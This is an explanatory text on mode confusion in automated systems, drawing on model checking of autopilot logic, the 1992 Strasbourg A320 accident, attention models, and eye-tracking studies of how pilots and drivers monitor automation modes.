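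The two diagrams, run side by side, show where they separate:

| Event | Cruise control | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sets 40 mph | Holding 40 | Cruise control is in charge |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Overridden, with 40 still set | Driver is in charge |
| Driver lifts foot and car slows to 40 | Holding 40 | Driver is in charge |

The last row is an error state. The system enters it automatically, whereas every other transition requires the driver to press or switch something.

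The other two problems can also occur in the same car. When the driver brakes, the cruise control disengages but keeps the speed of 40 in memory, and pressing "resume" engages it again. A driver who doesn't know about the stored speed is in a blocking state, because bumping the button would change the mode unexpectedly. If the driver presses "resume" before setting any speed, nothing happens because there is no speed to resume, and the driver is in an augmenting state.

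A light that came on whenever the cruise control was engaged would remove the ambiguity on the ramp. The driver would know that the cruise control was going to take over, but would also need a display of the set speed to know when. Andre and Degani insist that the display should keep track of the state without relying on the driver's memory. This standard is strict, since drivers do remember some of what they have done, but this driver's memory failed after only ten miles.

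### Searching autopilot logic for surprises

An autopilot has too many combinations of modes for an analyst to check easily by hand, so researchers turned to model checking. Their favourite test case came from a NASA simulator study by Everett Palmer, in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9s and MD-88s. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, entered that altitude. This armed "altitude capture", the function that stops a climb at the selected altitude.

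A little above 4,000 feet, the autopilot changed by itself to a capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. Because the capture was now under way, the autopilot disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which switched the autopilot from capture mode to vertical speed mode. With the capture function disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed through that altitude. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign on the display that the function was no longer armed was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from one window.

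Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, reduced this system to two variables. One was the autopilot's pitch mode, which had four possible values, and the other was whether altitude capture was armed. His imaginary pilot had a single belief about capture: once armed, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. Rushby then stated when the pilot and the machine agree:

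pilot expects a capture ⇔ (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is "capture")

The symbol ⇔ means that the two sides must be true together or false together. A program called Murφ tried the possible events in every order, looking for a sequence that broke this rule. In about a quarter of a second it found one with three steps: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. The same sequence had occurred in the simulator.

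Palmer and the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson had already found the same problem without a model checker. Leveson had compiled about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors, including indirect transitions. She and Palmer wrote a formal description of the relevant parts of the MD-88 autopilot and searched it by hand for these transitions. To fix the problem, they proposed keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft had reached the altitude.

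When Rushby checked the repaired design, he found a new mismatch. If the pilot pressed the altitude hold button partway through the climb, the autopilot would now disarm the capture function, but the pilot would still expect a capture. He corrected this and found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button again after the autopilot had entered capture mode, the pilot would expect to have cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. One more change fixed this, and the program confirmed that no mismatches remained in any of the 7 states the model could reach.

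Finding the original trap is weak evidence for the method, because Rushby knew it was there. The surprises in the repaired design are more persuasive, because Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have unwanted effects but had not reported these. Still, the surprises are faults in a simplified model, and Rushby says he has no idea whether the model matches the real autopilot. The range of cases is also narrow, since *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001) applies another model-checking approach to the same simulator incident.

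Rushby also cites Degani and Heymann, who found that pilots of a current autopilot could not accurately predict the effects of certain actions. Pilots have trouble with this kind of logic even when they have time to think. Mauro and colleagues gave 89 airline pilots a written puzzle about a climbing aircraft that had begun to capture its target altitude. Air traffic control then assigned an altitude below the aircraft, the pilot entered it, and the aircraft kept climbing without levelling off. About half the pilots gave only acceptable explanations, and 42 percent gave no acceptable explanation.

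One possible explanation comes from another of Rushby's papers. In the vertical speed mode he describes, the selected altitude limits a climb only if it is above the aircraft. At Bangalore, by contrast, selecting a lower altitude during acquisition probably sent the aircraft down with its engines at idle. A pilot who had learned one rule would be badly wrong about an aircraft that followed the other. Rushby suggests checking a pilot's model of one aircraft against the logic of the next one they will fly, so that instructors know which differences to stress.

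### What the checks leave out

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot. He added an event called "whoops" that could reverse the pilot's belief about the capture function at any moment. The program then found many mismatches. Next, he added a light that showed whether capture was armed, and made the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action.

This result shows that the light provides enough information, but it cannot show that a pilot would look at the light, because Rushby's model assumes the pilot does. He acknowledges that his approach cannot help with problems of attention or predict whether a pilot will recall the right mental model at the right time.

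In Palmer's incident, the captain moved the wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot entered capture mode. No display could have stopped him, because people can't read and react that fast. The aircraft then had roughly 900 feet left to climb, which takes about 14 seconds at 4,000 feet per minute. A clearer signal might have helped during that time, but Rushby's model doesn't include time, so it can't distinguish a tenth of a second from 14 seconds. One way to account for time is to pair model checking with a simulation of pilots and aircraft, as *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) does.

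Whether a design passes a check also depends on which user the analyst imagines. The A320's display had a distinct code for OPEN DESCENT, so the design would pass if the imagined pilot read the codes after every event and therefore always knew the mode. It would fail if the imagined pilot thought that turning the altitude knob only changed a number, because they would be wrong as soon as they turned it down during acquisition. The actual crew read the code correctly but ran out of time working out why it was there, so neither imagined pilot would represent them.

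Feary's approach partly fills this gap. It uses the list of design features to find possible trouble spots, then tests whether users can complete realistic tasks there within a set time and how hard they find it to predict what the automation will do next.

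## The mental work of predicting what automation will do next

Rushby's imaginary pilot checked a light before every action and always understood it. A real pilot must know when to look, find the right indication, read it, combine it with others, interpret the combination through a mental model, project it forward in time, and compare the result with what the crew intended. A failure at any of these steps can lead to a wrong prediction. The display in the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 made most of these steps harder.

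### The Strasbourg display

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon hit a mountain in cloud about 10 nautical miles short of the runway at Strasbourg. Of the 96 people aboard, 87 died. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was descending on autopilot at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the roughly 800 the approach required.

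The captain had briefed the approach as a 3.3-degree descent. On the A320's control panel, pilots used the same knob and window to set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", because it left off the last two zeros of the vertical speed. Letters a third the size of the digits showed which mode was active, and a button in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob, switched between the two.

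To compare the two settings, multiply the aircraft's ground speed by the tangent of the descent angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so at 145 knots:

145 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute

The aircraft was moving at about 170 knots over the ground. At that speed, a 3.3-degree descent is about 990 feet per minute, while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute has a slope of about 11 degrees.

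| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 82 | Co-pilot warns that the aircraft is turning inside the approach path, and captain selects a new heading |
| 74 | Controller clears the crew for final approach |
| 67 | Captain asks for more flap |
| 65 | Captain selects another heading |
| 58 | Descent begins |
| 44 | Descent rate passes 1,000 feet per minute |
| About 40 | Vertical speed display turns amber |
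| 28 | Captain extends the airbrakes |
| 18 | Aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its distance |
| 16 | Captain remarks, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend" |

The flight recorder did not store which of the two modes was active, so the investigators had to infer it. In their simulation, even the steepest angle a pilot could select, 9.9 degrees, produced only about 3,050 feet per minute. The moment at which the autopilot began to ease off its nose-down command also matched vertical speed mode. They concluded that the aircraft was almost certainly in that mode, but they could not establish why, and they kept three explanations:

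- The captain believed he had selected an angle. He had forgotten to change mode, or had pressed an identical button beside the knob that showed altitude in metres. The investigators thought this "quite probable".
- The captain knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled in "33" mechanically, because 3.3 was the number from his briefing. They thought this "quite probable" too.
- The mode button failed, or the panel passed the autopilot a different value from the one on display. They thought this "not very probable".

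Later accounts express more confidence in a mode mix-up than the French report supports. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* says the investigators found one "highly probable", and the NTSB treated it as a fact when comparing the accident with the *Royal Majesty*. The FAA adds that the window was later changed to show all four digits, "-3300". This would help a pilot who had made either mistake, but not if the panel had passed on a corrupted value.

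Certification testing did not reveal the problem. Crews made 97 recorded errors in 70 test flights, 20 of them in a simulator, and the analysts attributed none to the way the flight deck presented its modes. The investigators estimated from reported incidents that crews made this kind of mistake, and failed to notice it for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours, so 70 flights were very unlikely to include one.

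### From looking to predicting

A pilot knows when to look only if he expects a change or something signals that one has happened. The captain at Strasbourg started the descent himself, so he had a reason to check the mode annunciations then. A white box around the new mode marked the change for ten seconds. But both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and neither mentioned the change. In two similar incidents, crews learned that they were in the wrong mode from a ground proximity warning, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. Air Inter had not fitted this system to its A320s.

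Operators can find the right indication only if they know where to look and the display shows it. Airbus taught pilots to make a selection on the control panel and then check it on the main flight display. This worked for heading, altitude and speed, but the main display did not show the target for vertical speed or descent angle. Pilots could check that number only in the window where "33" and "3.3" looked alike. Sarter and Woods describe a related "keyhole" problem in workplaces built around computer screens, where people monitor a large system through a screen that shows only a small part of it at a time.

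A pilot has to look almost straight at a mode annunciation to read it. The investigators put the limit at about 2 degrees from the centre of gaze, roughly an inch at arm's length. Farther out, a pilot can notice a box appear but can't read the letters inside it. A pilot who has just selected a mode may take the box's appearance as confirmation. If the pilot pressed the wrong button and the mode never changed, the mistake is even harder to catch, because the pilot has to notice that an expected change didn't happen.

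Pilots also have to combine indications. A pilot needs "V/S" for the unit and "33" for the rate of descent, and must remember one while looking at the other. An interruption between the two glances can keep the pilot from connecting them, and a pilot who is sure of the mode may read only the number and rely on memory for the mode.

Interpretation depends on the pilot's mental model, which takes time on the aircraft to build. The A320's steering guidance used crossed bars in one mode and a small aircraft symbol in the other, but this difference helps only a pilot who has learned which symbol belongs to which mode. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. A wrong model can also make a symptom look like a separate problem. The captain evidently noticed that the speed was too high and extended the airbrakes to correct it, apparently without asking why an aircraft with idling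 engines was accelerating.

Projection means working out where the present state leads, including any future mode changes. The A320's map showed the route ahead, but no display showed the descent path against the terrain. A pilot who had read the descent rate correctly would still have had to calculate the time remaining. At 3,300 feet per minute, or 55 feet per second, an aircraft at 5,000 feet would reach the height of the crash site, 2,620 feet, in about 43 seconds. Operators who lack the time to project ahead tend to assume that the current state is fine.

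The last step is to compare the projection with the plan. This is easiest when both are in the same units, but the plan at Strasbourg was an angle and the vertical speed display gave a rate. The crew could also check their height against the minimums on the approach chart at 9 and 7 miles from a radio beacon, but the cockpit recording contains no sign that they made the 9-mile check. The steering bars were centred because the aircraft was following the autopilot's target, but a pilot could easily take this to mean that the descent was going to plan.

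Nobody knows at which of these steps the crew's monitoring failed. The Commission of Investigation thought the crew had almost stopped checking the vertical path once the descent began, and it acknowledged that its conclusions about the displays were partly subjective.

### Attention and expectation

A pilot must already expect a mode change to look at the mode annunciation at the right moment. Pilots are therefore least likely to see the transitions they don't expect, which are the ones they most need the display to show them. The investigators found that the A320's annunciations were legible enough for a pilot who was waiting for a change, but did not always attract the attention of one who wasn't. They thought the displays of the vertical path as a whole had the same weakness, in that they could not adequately warn a crew who misunderstood the flight path.

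Strasbourg only partly fits this pattern, because the captain commanded the change himself. He expected a descent, but probably a different one. With an indirect mode change, the pilot may not have taken any action that would signal when to check.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of where people look, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots at work. They give the formula as

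P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability of attending to an "area of interest", such as one display. The capital letters describe the display and the situation, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each one influences the person:

- Salience (S) is how much an event stands out, for example by flashing.
- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head to the display. It is the only term that reduces attention.
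- Expectancy (EX) is how likely the person thinks it is that something new will appear there.
- Value (V) is the importance of the information, or the cost of missing it.

Suppose a pilot is looking at the map when the mode annunciation changes 18 degrees away. The software divides this angle by 90, so the effort is 0.2. It rates a change that brightens the display as 2 on a salience scale of 1 to 4, which becomes 0.5 here to match the other terms. For this illustration, both displays have a moderate value of 0.67, all the weights are 1, and the pilot expects the map to keep changing.

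| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode annunciation, change expected | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.97 |
| Mode annunciation, change unexpected | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

These scores can exceed 1, so they have to be converted into probabilities. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) describes SEEV as combining the four terms with a probabilistic choice. The simplest version divides each score by the total for the displays competing for attention. The pilot's next look then goes to the annunciation 54 percent of the time if the change is expected (1.97 out of 3.64), but 37 percent if it isn't (0.97 out of 2.64). After ten seconds the white box disappears and salience falls to zero. The chance that the next look goes to an unexpected change then falls to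 22 percent, although the new mode is still displayed and matters as much as before.

A brighter alert box would be more salient, but Steelman, McCarley and Wickens warn in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that salience alone does not guarantee that people will notice an alert, because their tasks and the surrounding display also matter.

Modellers estimate expectancy from how often a display changes. Gore and colleagues give the example of a steady descent, where the pilot expects the altimeter reading to fall at a constant rate and so has little reason to check for a change in that rate. A mode annunciation that changes a few times per flight also gets a low expectancy, however important each change is. This method fits habitual scanning well, but it fits less well when a pilot knows that a particular change is due, unless the modeller raises the expectancy for that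 moment.

Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between the predictions of an extended version of the model and the way pilots divided their attention in a Boeing 747 simulator. In a simpler simulation, its predictions of how quickly and accurately pilots noticed mode annunciations correlated above 0.95 with the results. Those last correlations compare experimental conditions, so they are of little use for predicting whether a particular pilot will see a particular change.

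The direct evidence on expectation is more mixed. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which something abnormal happened, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the instrument panel. Pilots missed 48 percent of these events when nothing had gone wrong earlier in the experiment to make them expect one, and 29 percent when something had. But the whole difference came from events outside the window, where the miss rates were 50 and 23 percent. For events inside the cockpit, the rate was 41 percent in both cases.

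This result is some evidence against a simple version of the argument, since mode annunciations are inside the cockpit. But the pilots had not been told to expect any of these events at a particular moment, so the result doesn't refute the argument. An earlier engine failure may make a pilot warier in general without giving the pilot a reason to look at a particular light. The pooled studies therefore don't show how much it helps to know that a specific mode change is coming.

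### Why the work comes at the worst time

Woods and Sarter state that the greater the trouble in the underlying process, or the faster events move, the more information people must process to cope, which Woods calls the escalation principle. People need to monitor more, communicate more and divide their attention among more things. If the automation is hard to follow, they must do the extra work of following it at the same time. Wiener called automation that adds work in this way "clumsy".

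In the 24 seconds before the descent at Strasbourg, the captain selected two headings and asked for flap while the controller cleared the approach. During the next 20 seconds, the crew lowered the landing gear and the co-pilot spoke to the controller. The aircraft was still left of its approach path, and correcting this was a reasonable use of their attention. Together, these tasks left the crew less attention for checking the descent mode.

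Some of this work may have come from putting off a task. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to the angle mode before the turn back towards the runway. The investigators suggested that the captain delayed the switch because heading mode made it easier to follow the controller's instructions. If so, he had to remember a small task during one of the busiest minutes of the flight instead of doing it in a quieter one.

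The layout of the controls made it easy to forget to switch modes. Under pressure, people tend to drop the steps that seem to contribute least to the immediate goal. A pilot could set a number and start the descent with one continuous movement of the knob, and the aircraft would descend whether or not the pilot had first pressed the mode button.

People sometimes miss less when they are busy, which doesn't contradict the escalation principle. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 47 percent of abnormal events in cruise but 39 percent during arrival and approach. Wickens and colleagues suggest that pilots are more vigilant near an airport. Greater vigilance can offset some of the extra work, but it doesn't give them more time for the arithmetic. A pilot who is puzzled by a mode an hour into a cruise can stop and think it through, whereas the crew at Strasbourg had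 less than a minute.

### Why "watch more closely" does little

Telling pilots to watch the mode annunciations may persuade them that the annunciations matter, but it doesn't tell them when to look. To be sure of catching a box that lasts ten seconds, a pilot would have to look at least six times a minute, or 360 times an hour. The pilot would see nothing new on nearly all of those looks, and people look less often at places where nothing happens. Each look also takes attention from something else. The investigators similarly said that operators who trust the automation too much check it too rarely, while those with no trust at all would have to check constantly and would soon have no attention left for anything else.

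Requiring pilots to announce mode changes has the same problem. Air Inter already had this rule, and the crew had not been following it consistently even before the final descent. In *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation accepted that poor cross-checking had contributed to the accident. But it thought similar lapses could happen again "whatever the level of training may be", and asked for changes to the displays as well.

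A more specific instruction can work better. The height check at 9 miles specifies when a pilot should look, what to read and what number to expect. If the crew had made this check, they would have found the aircraft about 550 feet too low with 18 seconds left. The investigators calculated that stopping the descent would take 5 to 7 seconds once the crew acted, so the crew could probably have avoided the mountain by reacting promptly. But they had to remember the check while they were busy, and apparently they did not.

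A fixed order for scanning the instruments is also unlikely to be enough. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, a simulator study of 19 airline pilots, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found that those who caught planted problems tended to shift their gaze to the relevant display. The researchers treat monitoring as a cycle in which pilots form questions from their current understanding, and those questions determine where they look next. A pilot whose understanding is wrong may never ask the question that would expose the mistake.

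## What pilots and drivers look at and what they miss

Researchers use eye trackers to record where operators look. The most informative study of this kind for automation is by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007), who combined eye tracking with a record of what the pilots did and a test of what they knew.

### The Boeing 747-400 experiment

In the study reported in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator. They used real airline checklists, and the second pilot on each flight was working with the experimenters.

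The flight included ordinary complications, such as a change of runway and a new cruise altitude. Three times, the experimenters also replaced a mode annunciation with one that would not normally appear at that stage of a flight. The aircraft flew as before, so a pilot could detect the change only by reading the annunciation and realising that it made no sense.

The FAA report *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that pilots spent 31 percent of their time looking at the main flight display and 25 percent looking at the navigation display. They spent only 2.5 percent looking at the mode annunciations, and a typical glance at one lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same display.

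The experimenters planted a wrong annunciation three times, and each time 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it. Only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong, which is one detection in 30 to 36 chances. If all 20 pilots had looked every time and noticed at the same rate, there would have been about two detections in 60 chances, so getting pilots to look more often would have helped very little here.

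This was a harsh test, because pilots had no other reason to be suspicious. The researchers also had to infer what pilots noticed from their words and actions. A pilot might have seen the odd annunciation, checked that the aircraft was flying correctly, and dismissed the annunciation as a simulator quirk.

The change of cruise altitude is better evidence because it had consequences. When pilots entered the new altitude in the flight management computer, the automation went into a vertical navigation mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the current altitude. In this mode the aircraft does not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only 4 of the 20 pilots changed to the correct mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing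 about it. Many pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain the failure.

Poor scanning habits may explain the seven pilots who apparently never looked at the annunciation, but not the nine who did. Mumaw and Billman suggest that those nine either did not register which version of vertical navigation was active or did not understand what it would do. Eye tracking alone cannot show which, so the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge.

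A glance also doesn't prove that a pilot was paying attention. Mumaw and Billman cite work by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, who found that pilots' minds sometimes wander while their eyes stay on the instruments. A pilot may also be looking at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. Conversely, a pilot may notice a change without looking straight at it, since people can pick up movement at the edge of their vision.

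### How often pilots check the mode

Other studies find that pilots spend little time looking at the annunciations, but their figures vary. Hüttig and colleagues (1999) tracked the flying pilot in a small number of Airbus A340 simulations and found an average of 4.7 percent of the time. Dill and Young, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, found that at least one of the two pilots was looking at the annunciations for about 12 percent of a flight. Their ten crews flew more than 230 approaches in a NASA simulator, many in bad weather and heavy traffic. Pilots have more reason to check the mode on a busy approach than on an hour-long trip, and counting either pilot also raises the figure.

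For catching a change, the timing of a glance matters more than the total. The 747 pilots spent the equivalent of 90 seconds an hour on the annunciations. At 0.40 seconds a glance, that is about 225 glances, or one every 16 seconds. If these glances came entirely at random, a pilot would look within ten seconds of any given change about 46 percent of the time:

1 − e^(−10/16) ≈ 0.46

A researcher who found that pilots looked within ten seconds of half the changes could not conclude that the changes had attracted their attention.

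*Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs* (Björklund and colleagues, 2006) found almost exactly this figure. As Sarter describes the study, twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a moving simulator with Boeing 737 displays. The pilots caused 247 of the 418 mode transitions, and the automation caused the other 171. Pilots looked at the annunciation within ten seconds after 47 percent of transitions and between ten and twenty seconds after another 13 percent. They did not look at it at all after the remaining 40 percent. The close match with the 46 percent estimate is partly luck, because that estimate comes from different pilots in a different aircraft.

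Dill and Young measured how often crews looked at the annunciations from five seconds before a mode transition to five seconds after it, and compared this with the rest of the flight. Crews looked slightly less often around transitions. Half of each ten-second window came before anything had changed, which would dilute any increase but not turn it into a decrease. Dill and Young conclude that pilots probably did not see most annunciations change, and so had to remember the old mode to recognise a new one.

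Björklund and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often pilots looked at transitions they had caused and those the automation had caused. This fits poorly with the idea that expectation directs attention, since pilots who have just selected a mode know when to check it. The rates could be similar because pilots may skip that check when they already feel sure of the answer, and may miss the automation's transitions because they don't know when to look.

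In a 2004 paper quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), Boeing researchers estimated that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode annunciation changes, even though a green box appears around each new mode. They also counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner.

Pilots remember very little of what the mode annunciations show. Diez and colleagues (2001) had five Boeing 777 pilots fly a desktop simulator and interrupted each flight six times to ask about the instruments. The pilots recalled altitude, airspeed, engine power and position accurately. They could generally say that some mode was engaged but not which one, and they did worst on the different versions of vertical navigation. People don't always memorise what they can easily look up, so poor recall is weaker evidence than a failure to act, though these pilots did remember altitude, which was just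 as easy to look up.

### Whether a second pilot helps

The 40 percent of transitions that went unchecked in Björklund and colleagues' study seems to be a rate per pilot, because the flying pilot checked 56 percent and the other pilot 65 percent, which average about 60. If the two pilots' misses were independent, about 15 percent of transitions would be missed by both (0.44 × 0.35). If they tended to miss the same ones, that share could be as high as 35 percent.

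Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, gives some reason to expect an overlap. He tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews from two UK airlines as they flew simulated arrivals at Heathrow. Each pilot took each role with the autopilot on and with it off. The figures are average seconds of looking during a stretch of 375 seconds:

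| Pilot and display | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude display | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude display | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Flying pilot, navigation display | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation display | 36.4 | 50.5 |

The attitude display shows whether the aircraft is banked and whether its nose is up or down. When the autopilot took over, the flying pilot looked at this display far less and at the navigation display more. The monitoring pilot also shifted attention from the attitude display to the navigation display, rather than compensating by watching the attitude display more closely. With the autopilot on, the two pilots divided their time between these displays in nearly the same way.

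Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests it may have caused some accidents that investigators attribute to "inadequate" monitoring. Two pilots who neglect the same instrument give little more protection than one. But his totals don't show whether both pilots looked at an instrument at the same time. Pilots who took turns would produce the same totals as pilots who always looked together, but would leave a display unwatched for much less time.

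The two roles do differ in other ways. Dolan (2026) reports in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* that Sophie-Marie Stasch, Yannik Hilla and Wolfgang Mack could tell the flying pilot from the monitoring pilot by gaze alone. In Dill and Young's simulator, the flying pilot looked outside more and the monitoring pilot looked more at the displays. Sarter concludes from the available studies that crews tend to divide the work during take-off and abandoned landings but watch much the same things on approach.

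### Noticing a change from the aircraft's behaviour

The eye-tracking results help explain why crews usually discover a mismatch by noticing what the aircraft does. They watch altitude, speed and position closely, so they notice when one of these goes wrong. Rosenkrans describes a report from a DC-9 crew cruising at about 34,000 feet. The first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb. Light turbulence hid the slow climb, and the crew found out only when an altitude alert sounded, with the aircraft 250 feet too high. In another report, turbulence from a preceding aircraft changed a Boeing 737's roll mode mid-turn. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

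Neither incident shows how often crews notice a change from the annunciation, because crews that notice promptly have nothing to report. Experiments avoid this problem. Rosenkrans cites one from 1995 in which researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The cockpit annunciated every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

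Watching the aircraft is in many respects a sensible strategy, because it can reveal a wrong mode, a wrong target or a broken instrument even when the pilot doesn't suspect one. One pilot in a survey published by AeroSafety World (2010) described "treating the automation like a bad copilot" and watching everything the aircraft did during mode transitions. Björklund and colleagues likewise concluded that crews kept track of the autopilot by means other than the annunciations. If so, the pilots in their study sometimes knew the mode without reading the annunciation, and the 40 percent figure overstates how often they were confused.

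The disadvantage is that the aircraft has to depart from the plan before anyone can notice a problem. Suppose an aircraft is climbing to an assigned altitude, with other traffic 1,000 feet above that altitude. The autopilot's capture function disarms when the aircraft still has 1,000 feet to climb. Nothing looks wrong until the aircraft flies through its target altitude, and an alert sounds 250 feet above it.

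| Rate of climb | Time to reach the traffic's altitude after the mode change | Time left when the alert sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet per minute | 80 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4,000 feet per minute | 30 seconds | 11 seconds |

In both cases, a crew that relies on the alert loses more than 60 percent of the time available. The crew can save some of the remaining time by acting before they know the cause, as the DC-9's first officer did when he disconnected the autopilot and descended by hand.

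In the 747 experiment, missing the descent point left the crew with extra height to lose. As a rule of thumb, pilots allow about three nautical miles for every thousand feet of descent. At a ground speed of 480 knots, an aircraft covers eight nautical miles a minute, so each minute the crew spend wondering why it is still level uses up the distance needed to descend about 2,700 feet. They can make this up with airbrakes or a faster descent, but only if no altitude restriction is too close ahead.

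More capable automation can make this problem worse. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran a full-mission simulation of the A320, then one of the most automated airliners. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed more often to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation was doing something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest this was because the automation acted more independently and its functions were more closely connected.

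A pilot who is absorbed in another task can miss the aircraft's altitude as well as the automation's mode. Sarter recounts a French study of simulated abandoned landings in which one pilot flying the aircraft was concentrating on setting targets on the control panel and overshot an altitude of 2,500 feet. He did not notice the overshoot on his main flight display, even though his co-pilot called out that they were passing 3,000 feet.

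### Drivers who do not know which mode is active

*Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface knowledge* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could tell what a partly automated car was doing. Eighty drivers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz that could hold its speed, its distance from the car ahead and its place in the lane. Half the drivers first had a short introduction to the dashboard symbols.

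Most drivers without the introduction had trouble recognising when lane centring was inactive. The introduction helped many of those who received it, but they often could not explain why lane centring had stopped working. Both groups struggled when the car had not yet detected a vehicle ahead. Knowing the symbols evidently helps drivers identify the mode more than it helps them understand why the car is in it.

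The researchers had asked these drivers to watch a video, so the drivers had good reason to look at the dashboard. People on a real road have other things to watch and may do worse, although they can also feel the steering, which may warn them sooner than a video would. Mica Endsley, an expert on situation awareness, recorded her own six months with a Tesla Model S. In the account she published in 2017, she reported mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. One driver's experience is little evidence of how common such confusion is, but it shows that expertise doesn't prevent it.

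Noticing a change in the automation from how the vehicle behaves works less well in a car because there is little room for error. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If lane centring stops and the car drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the line in less than two seconds. An airline crew who learn of a mode change from the altimeter often have longer to recover.

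### Complacency and its critics

A common explanation for missed mode changes is complacency, the idea that people who trust automation check it too seldom. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not disappear with simple practice. On this account, complacency is more a way of dividing attention than a form of laziness. The automation's reliability matters because looking away from something that seldom fails usually does no harm.

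In the survey with the "bad copilot" remark, many pilots said their trust depended on how reliable the automation seemed, and they watched it more closely when they expected errors. These answers describe what pilots believe they do, though, and the 747 pilots' behaviour suggests that watching closely may not be enough.

The word "complacency" becomes much less useful when researchers apply it to the failure it is supposed to explain. In a survey of pilots at a US airline, published in AeroSafety World in 2010, Hemant Bhana classed failing to notice the automation's mode after a distraction, such as reprogramming the flight computer, as "distraction complacency". This is circular, as is inferring low observability from the fact that a crew missed something. A distracted pilot who did not trust the automation at all would fall into the same category.

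To avoid this circularity, a researcher has to say how much monitoring would have been enough. Jarvis quotes a demanding standard from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, which advises pilots to monitor the instruments "just as you would when you are manually flying". In his study, the pilots who were flying cut their time on the attitude display by more than three-quarters when the autopilot came on, so by that standard they were complacent on normal flights. Complacency in this sense can't explain why a particular crew missed a particular change, because it also describes crews on flights where nothing goes wrong.

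Looking less can also be a reasonable use of automation, since part of an autopilot's purpose is to free the pilot's attention for other things. *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, by Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues, found that higher levels of automation were associated with less time looking at important flight parameters, but also with better flying performance and lower workload.

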